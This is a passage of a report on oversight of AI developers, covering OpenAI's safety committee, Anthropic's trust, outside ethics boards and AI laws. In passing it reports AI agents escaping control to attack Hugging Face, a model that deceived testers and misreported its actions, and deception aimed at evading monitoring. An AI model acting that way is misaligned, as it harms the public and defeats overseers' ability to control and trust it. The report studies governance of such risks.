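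OpenAI's own directors may have known even less. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), nobody told them Microsoft had skipped the approval. One director found out from an employee in a corridor after a board meeting.

Microsoft's corrected account confirms that the test went ahead without prior approval. What the board did afterwards is unclear because its deliberations are not public. Microsoft's first account, given about 18 months after the test, was wrong, so its record of where the model had run was either poor or hard to find. The board had the right to approve releases, but Microsoft could evidently connect the model to a public product without that approval. The companies could have prevented this with a technical lock that opened only after the board recorded its consent. They would also have had to decide whether a small trial counts as a release.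 Schnurr found the same uncertainty in the EU's rules.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI founded its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024) reported that the committee could only make recommendations to the full board and that Altman was one of the directors leading it. Carrier Management (2024) lists OpenAI's chief scientist and head of security among the other members. Several members were therefore assessing work they were responsible for. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety practices.

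After that review, OpenAI made the committee more independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, alongside three other directors. Altman was no longer a member. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety of major models, and the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its concerns.

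The committee does not make the first decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety framework, a release goes through these stages:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards. It then makes a recommendation.
2. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation. He also appoints the group's members, or his designee does, and can decide without the group.
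3. The committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

If nobody at the third stage steps in, the chief executive's decision stands. The framework therefore protects against a bad decision only if the committee learns of it in time and has reason to doubt the executives' account.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. Its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, obtained conditions first. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the committee part of the nonprofit, and includes these terms:

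- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.
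- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- Within a year, at least one more director of the nonprofit must serve only there.

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains the same requirement for two separate directors. OpenAI met it on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who founded ARC, which tested GPT-4. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Those nine must oversee a company they also govern, although the rule about stockholders is meant to keep the two roles from conflicting on safety.

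### How the committee has used its powers

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its work, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Six months later, as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, he testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had resisted.

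This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power. But the testimony comes from the committee's own chair, and outsiders don't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocacy groups that opposed parts of the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security". The groups also found no public evidence that the committee has any dedicated staff. Its members are a few part-time directors, who could hardly check a company's claims about its monitoring code by themselves.

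Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. Any shortage of staff would therefore be partly the nonprofit's own choice, and most members of its board also govern the company.

### The 2026 pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Hugging Face attack tested these arrangements. In July, OpenAI said in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* that it had tightened its controls, which slowed research somewhat, and was regularly briefing the committee on them. An OpenAI statement in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) added that the committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The committee was therefore receiving information once the attack had become public, but Not For Private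 Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures, when stopping the tests could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its August account describes what its staff did during the pause but does not attribute the decision to the committee. The company again stopped training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September.

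OpenAI separately decided on 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority. Jain described a trade-off, because the model was also less inclined to give up when a task became difficult.

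The decision shows that people inside a developer can stop a valuable product. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers, and Jain's published remarks do not mention the committee. The committee may still have asked for the delay in private, or executives may have expected it to object. The power to halt releases can influence decisions even when no one uses it, but outsiders cannot conclude from this that the committee intervened.

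In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage of a model's development. It says OpenAI's decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording leaves unclear which decisions must reach the committee.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. This objection would hold even if the committee had ordered the delay, because its members are directors of OpenAI's parent. With the same test results and a stronger competitor, OpenAI could have released the model, and the public might never have learned how close the decision was.

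### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust influences the company through its board. The Trust had five trustees when Anthropic announced it in September 2023, none with a financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. Trustees choose their successors. The Trust also receives notice of actions that could significantly change the company.

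If the trustees think Anthropic is taking too much risk, they can appoint more cautious directors or replace the ones they have chosen. They do not vote on model releases. New directors could change the company's direction for years, but appointing them is a slow way to respond to a problem with next week's release. The directors also make their own decisions.

The Trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Jay Kreps, head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. But it fell behind the expected schedule. TIME had reported, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would choose three of five directors by November 2024. When Obsolete checked in May 2025, shortly before Hastings joined, Anthropic's website listed only four directors. During those months the Trust had less influence than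 the public had reason to expect, though the delay does not prove that it lacked the power to act.

Critics have also questioned whether the Trust would survive a serious conflict with investors. Anthropic disclosed in its announcement that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement went wrong. The precaution is reasonable because nobody elects the trustees, but stockholders could also use it to remove them for doing their job. The strength of the Trust's protection depends on how large the majority must be and who holds the shares.

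There is no public record of the Trust forcing Anthropic to change a safety decision. The Trust's discussions are private, so the lack of one could reflect agreement, quiet influence or inactivity.

### When the company can rewrite the standard

Internal overseers usually check whether a company follows rules it wrote itself. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. According to TIME, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

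Anthropic argued that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it said, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Critics answered that the promise mattered most under this kind of pressure. A company that keeps a safety promise only when convenient gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next one. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He also saw the change as evidence that society was not keeping up with the risks.

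Anthropic's argument has some merit, because one company's pause would not stop the others. But the old promise was easier to check, because an overseer could look at whether the required safeguards were in place. Under the new condition, the overseer must also judge whether Anthropic is in the lead, which depends on competitors' unreleased models. The company can also avoid a delay by concluding that it is not in the lead.

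The Trust had no veto over such changes. Under the policy that Obsolete examined in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, had to propose any revision, and the board had to approve it "in consultation with" the Trust. An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had followed this procedure could find no fault even if a revision weakened the standard.

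OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Because this minimum depends on the competitor's safeguards, a careless competitor can lower it.

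The same framework says that OpenAI will halt development of a model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August 2026, and four days later its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework still contained no standard for such models, so the company was improvising one. OpenAI could argue that it had done enough by announcing new safeguards in August and promising to update the framework. Even so, the committee would have been judging Astra against requirements that the company wrote when it already had the model.

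A company can also keep two standards. In 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its older framework, to show how it meets legal requirements. OpenAI says the older framework remains the foundation and goes beyond the law. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework weaker, partly because it mostly covers publicly released models, whereas the older one also covers internal use. An overseer therefore has to state which framework a finding of compliance refers to.

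The committee can halt a release that OpenAI's thresholds would permit, which offers some protection if those thresholds are weakened. But its members would have to notice the change and be willing to overrule executives who had followed the written rules. The memorandum with California requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. Under the 2025 version, proposed updates go through the ordinary process, in which the chief executive decides and the board can reverse the decision.

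## Outside advisory boards and whether companies followed them

Some organisations that develop or use AI have appointed boards of outside experts to advise them on ethics and safety. The members have jobs elsewhere, so they can usually object more freely than employees can. Boards at DeepMind, Google, Axon, Meta and an English police force have had very different histories. None of these boards reviewed the most capable AI models, so their histories provide evidence about how organisations treat their advisers, not about how to test a model.

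### Four degrees of power

A board's influence depends largely on what it can do when the company disagrees with it.

1. A board with the power to advise can tell the company what it thinks. The company can ignore the advice, and the public may never hear of it.
2. A board with the power to publish can release its findings without the company's permission. The company can still ignore them, but customers, journalists and regulators will know that it did.
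3. A board with the power to bind one decision can overrule the company in a particular case. It might order a social network to restore a deleted post, while the network keeps control of the rule that led to the deletion.
4. A board with the power to stop a product can block a release or withdraw something already in use.

If a company wants its chatbot to give medical advice, advisers could warn the executives against it. A board that can publish its advice could also warn patients. A board whose rulings are binding only in individual cases might make the company correct a particular answer. Only a board that can stop a product could keep the feature off the market.

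None of the five boards could stop a product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, but its members are directors of OpenAI's parent rather than outside advisers.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health division in February 2016 and appointed nine outside reviewers to scrutinise it. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), the reviewers had £50,000 a year from DeepMind, their own secretariat and the freedom to hire any expert without approval. They signed no nondisclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. Their chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, later wrote that they could see anything except confidential patient data. Their only real duty was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in its contents.

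The division's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. It did not yet use machine learning. To test it, the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in autumn 2015, before the panel existed.

The reviewers used their budget to check DeepMind's claims. A security firm they hired found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the reviewers published the firm's reports. A lawyer they hired concluded that DeepMind had handled the records only on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, agreed with the lawyer about DeepMind's role and ruled in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the law.

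DeepMind acted on much of the panel's advice. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) judged that the company had dealt with the security weaknesses and greatly improved its work with patients. DeepMind also agreed to let the panel judge it each year against 12 principles the reviewers had written. Experts hired by the panel recommended a new hazard analysis for every change to Streams, since even a small change to an alert could confuse a doctor.

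In their second report, the reviewers also asked whether DeepMind's promises could outlast its current managers. Google's parent company, Alphabet, might order the division to break its promises, or a new chief executive might drop them. The reviewers asked DeepMind to find ways to make its commitments reliable even where the law did not enforce them. King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that its business model was still in development and that it would look for ways to make its legal agreements with hospitals clearer. The reply did not answer the question about promises that were not legally binding.

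Five months later, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They said hospitals would keep strict control of patient data, but did not mention the panel. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind had confirmed it would scrap the panel in its existing form because the panel was too focused on the UK for an international business. Medical Device Network later found that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel.

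The panel could publish its concern about Alphabet, but it had no power to delay the reorganisation. Huppert, in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, calls the results "a mixed bag". He credits the panel with several improvements, some of which continued after the move, but thinks it had too little time and too low a profile to earn public trust. He also found a disadvantage in having no confidentiality agreement, because it meant nobody could tell the reviewers about Alphabet's confidential plans.

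The panel had less independence in choosing members than in doing research. Under rules agreed by 2018, the reviewers' chair helped nominate new members, but a DeepMind executive made the final decision. Most of the evidence for the panel's influence comes from its own reports and its chair, although outsiders can check some of it against the expert reports the panel published.

### Google's 2019 council

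Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 and said it would review the company's AI projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Its eight members were to advise on subjects such as face recognition and biased algorithms. They would have met four times that year, according to *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week* (Adams, 2019).

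Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reports that within a week one of the eight appointees had declined to serve and Google employees had organised a petition against another. Adams traces the outcry to Google's appointment of the leader of a right-wing think tank. On 4 April Google added a note to its announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), saying that it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions.

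The council closed before it was clear how much access or money it would have, or whether Google would follow its advice. Its failure is therefore evidence about how to choose members, not about whether companies follow advice. Google might have avoided the dispute by asking employees and outside critics about the candidates before announcing them, though it might then have struggled to agree on a list.

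### Axon, face recognition and armed drones

Axon sells Taser stun guns, body cameras and software to police forces. Its AI ethics board could only advise, but its members saw products the company was still considering and could inform the public about them. In its first report, in 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon accepted this. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, as saying at the time that "current face matching technology raises serious ethical concerns".

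According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on number-plate readers. Axon set up a group of community representatives because the board insisted that the company's ultimate customers should be the community, not the police.

In spring 2022 Axon asked the board about a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls the trial would need and began writing a public report.

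On 2 June, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras. Board members had pleaded with the company not to announce it. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup that the company's operating principles required it to consult the board first (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

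Nine of the 12 members resigned four days after the announcement. One was Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The members had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time they objected both to the plan and to the company's decision to bypass them.

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations probably increased the pressure on the company, but so did criticism from others. A board can also use a mass resignation only once. The Markup reported the following year that Axon had bought a maker of military drones.

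The 2019 advice on face recognition lasted longer, but Axon continued to research the technology after announcing a pause, according to EFF's *Axon Tests Face Recognition Body Worn Cameras* (2025). In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras* reports that up to 50 officers took part and that the police had a list of 6,341 flagged people.

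Friedman said Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting, while Axon described the trial as field research, according to Sentinel Colorado. Alberta's privacy commissioner said the police had failed to get approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The trial was still drawing criticism in April 2026. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab called it probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

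Axon could reasonably argue that the advice was out of date. Smith had accepted it because of the technology's limits in 2019, and face recognition may have become more accurate since then. But greater accuracy would not answer every objection, because a more reliable camera can also track more people. Somebody independent needed to decide whether the reasons for the advice still applied, but by 2025 most of the people who had given it were no longer on Axon's board.

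### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has more formal power than the other four boards. Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can appeal to it over Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* explains that its rulings on these posts are binding, but its recommendations about Meta's rules are not. Meta has committed to answering every recommendation publicly.

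Meta funds its Oversight Board through a separate trust, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a single ruling. But the trust still needs new money from Meta. According to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, the company committed in 2024 to at least $30 million a year for three years, and the board announced the additional $13 million in May 2026. Even if spent in one year, the new money would be less than half the earlier annual amount. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* cites a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had considered abandoning the board.

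In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's US fact-checking programme and replaced it with notes written by users. He also relaxed the rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity, and said the old approach had led to too much censorship. In April, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for making the changes "hastily". The board could overrule Meta's decision on an individual post about immigration, but it could not make the company bring back the fact-checkers.

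The board has continued to criticize Meta publicly. In June 2026 it raised "serious questions" about how fairly Meta bans accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). In September, when Meta planned to test user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, the board warned of the risks but also saw advantages for free expression.

In October the Oversight Board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account for "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics suspected suppression. Even if a ruling later restores such content, people will have been unable to see it for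 days of an election campaign.

### How many recommendations Meta followed

Three published figures suggest that Meta follows roughly three-quarters of its Oversight Board's recommendations, but they measure different things. The board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and says that 74% are complete, in progress or, by Meta's account, work the company already does. If Meta was already doing the work, the advice may not have changed anything.

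Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company had committed to implement, or had only agreed to explore, 80% of the 326 Oversight Board recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. A recommendation that Meta studied for a year and then rejected could therefore count towards the 80%. Social Media Today wrote that Meta had "ultimately implemented" 75%, which goes further than Meta's or the Board's own wording.

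An appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations by status. Meta had completed 21 (24%), was working on 49, described 17 as long-term, and planned no further updates on two. These figures do not give a completion rate for all 326 recommendations, presumably because the list leaves out those Meta had settled earlier.

Some of the changes were substantial. The Oversight Board's annual report says that Meta started labelling AI-made images and videos in response to the board's recommendations. But a company can also accept advice that suits its existing plans. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) emphasised the board's help in reducing excessive removal of posts, which Zuckerberg had already made a goal in January.

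Even a perfect record of following recommendations would overstate a board's influence if the company did not refer its most important decisions to the board. Suppose a company refers 100 decisions that each affect 10,000 people and follows the board's advice on 80 of them, but decides alone on one that affects 10 million. It can truthfully say that it followed 80% of the board's advice, but those 80 decisions account for only about 7% of the people affected (800,000 out of 11 million).

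A better measure would start with a company's most important decisions in a given year. Researchers could record which ones the company referred to its board before acting, what the board advised, and whether the company changed its plans. This would include Axon's drones for schools, a decision on which the company bypassed its board and which a tally of accepted advice would omit. Researchers would also need to check whether companies still follow old recommendations. Axon's acceptance of the advice on face recognition would have counted as a complete success in any tally made before December 2025.

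### The West Midlands Police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, set up an ethics committee in 2019 to review the work of its new data analysis laboratory. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police's Ethics Committee Terms of Reference* (2019) says that the committee advises both the chief constable and the commissioner, an elected official who holds the force to account. If the chief constable ignores the committee's advice, the commissioner can ask why. The boards at Google and Axon did not advise anyone in a comparable role.

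The committee publishes its papers and minutes and has met at least quarterly. It reviews some projects as early proposals and others when they are almost ready for use. This lets it comment before officers come to depend on a tool, but it cannot stop a project.

The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *EC Responses and Advice* (2020) records how the police answered questions about a data project on modern slavery. One committee member wanted legal advice from outside the force. The police replied that their own legal department had provided the advice and that it was not clear what a second opinion would achieve. DeepMind's reviewers, by contrast, had their own budget and could hire a lawyer. The police still had to give a reason for refusing, which is publicly available.

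*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) used 26 interviews and other evidence to study the committee's influence. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory* describes the result as a transformation in officers' understanding of the ethical and technical issues. Officers who understand a tool's errors are less likely to trust it blindly, but their force may still use the tool unchanged. Researchers could use the committee's published papers to compare each tool before and after the advice.

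*Bridging the gap* makes clear that Marion Oswald, who led the study, also chaired the committee. Her position gave her detailed knowledge of its work and an interest in a favourable result. A study by people with no connection to the committee would be stronger evidence.

The committee has since become the Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. In 2024–25 it examined large language models as well as predictive tools, according to its *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*. Its remit has therefore widened as the force has adopted new technology, whereas DeepMind closed its panel when the business changed.

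### The five boards compared

| Board | Lifespan | Powers | Access to changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 2016 to 2018 | Advise and publish | Broad within the division, but not Alphabet's plans | Several improvements, then closure in a reorganisation |
| Google's council | Nine days in 2019 | Advise | None before it closed | Closure over its membership |
| Axon's ethics board | First report in 2019, mass resignation in 2022 | Advise and inform the public | Early view of many products, but no consultation on drones for schools | Face recognition paused, then tested in 2025 |
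| Meta's Oversight Board | Since 2020, with funding to 2028 | Advise, publish and bind decisions on posts | Appeals and questions that Meta refers | Many changes to rules, but no control over the January 2025 changes |
| West Midlands Police's committee | Since 2019 | Advise, with published minutes | Projects from early proposals to finished tools | Better understanding among officers, with less evidence of changes to tools |

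*Five outside advisory boards.*

Boards with more formal power did not always last longer. The West Midlands committee can only advise, but it has outlasted DeepMind's panel, which had its own budget and could publish whatever it liked. One likely reason is that the police kept bringing the committee new projects, and an elected official also wanted its advice. Alphabet had no similar reason to keep DeepMind's panel after the reorganisation.

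At both DeepMind and Axon, the board lost its influence when the company made a large decision without it, even though the company had followed much of its earlier advice. A company could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which decisions it must refer to its board, such as a new use for a weapon or a transfer of the business. The agreement would also need a penalty for breaking it. According to Friedman, Axon's operating principles already required consultation, but the board could do little except resign when the company ignored the principles.

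### Why failures are easier to find

Five boards are too few to show how often companies follow outside advice, and they are not a random sample. Journalists write about resignations and petitions, but seldom about meetings where executives quietly drop a bad idea. For example, the members who resigned from Axon's board described the company's withdrawal of its social media tool in the same statement that explained why they had lost faith in the company. If they had stayed, fewer people might have heard about this success.

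Suppose 100 companies have advisory boards, of which 60 succeed and 40 fail. If journalists report half of the failures but only one in 20 of the successes, the public will hear of 20 failures and three successes. Failures would then make up 87% of the known cases but only 40% of all boards.

Some of a board's successes would be almost impossible to count. An engineer may drop a proposal because she expects the board to object, and the board may never learn of it. But companies have good reasons to publicise advice they followed, and boards have reasons to claim credit for changes the company would have made anyway. A board can also fail without public notice if its members stop meeting.

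Researchers could avoid much of this bias by listing every advisory board that companies announced in one year and following all of them, including those that never made the news. They would need the minutes and the original proposals, because a list of accepted recommendations leaves out matters the company never referred to the board. Companies could make this possible by agreeing, when they create a board, to publish its minutes after a few years with trade secrets removed.

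## Laws, government institutes and the supervision of auditors

None of these boards could make a company hand over all its records or keep a promise after its managers had changed their minds. A legislature can require both and fine a company that refuses. But laws can take years to pass and are hard to amend, so their rules can go out of date, much as a review can.

### What law can add

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill can do little about poor access except report it, as SecureBio did with Astra. But under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents. If these are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It can also make the developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

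The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access or breaks its duties faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

Legal duties can also survive a change of company policy. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training by revising its own framework, but the EU AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the models it offers in the EU. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer can still weaken its promises if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

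Laws can also protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo, so an employee who reports only to them may need to find protection outside SB 53.

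### The rules in Europe, California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, normally every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

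SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it can comply by disclosing that none did.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. It is debatable whether OpenAI's agents met that description.

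The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that carried out most of the attack. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to one sponsor's office, a federal bill would replace the frontier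 safety laws of New York, California and Illinois with national rules.

### How fixed rules fall behind

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later. Legislators were still negotiating the text, so they could add a chapter on such models, but they would have needed a new law if they had finished a year earlier.

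Computing thresholds go out of date more gradually. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth of the computing power, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. Even at the slow end of the paper's range, one halving every 14 months, about 3 × 10^25 operations would be enough. In either case, the new model would fall below California's threshold despite performing as well as the older one.

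Legislators can help keep laws current by letting an agency adjust their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used in training, and can designate individual models below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

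A law can instead require a result, such as reducing catastrophic risk to an adequate level, and leave the method open. Such a rule stays relevant longer because it doesn't depend on one measurement, but it gives developers and courts more room to disagree about what "adequate" means.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 covers much of the same ground without legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company committed itself to four layers of control:

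- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts on the findings.

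This goes further than the AI Act in one respect, by explicitly covering training. But no public body receives the reports, and a company that ignores its commitments faces no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. Anthropic's broad terms for METR and OpenAI's much narrower terms for Apollo could both satisfy the accord.

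The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Until then, the main legal risk of breaking such a promise comes from general laws against misleading the public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

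Both of Bonta's claims use laws much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that one alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's testing. The other alleges that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

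The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named defendants liable, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court instead counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order that could change how the company tests its models.

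The case has already brought out new information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK cautions that these were incidents the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, but it is unclear whether the company gave the figure in response.

The case could reveal more if it reaches discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, which has a committee that can halt OpenAI's releases. The state could ask what the committee knew in May and June, which outside groups have been unable to find out.

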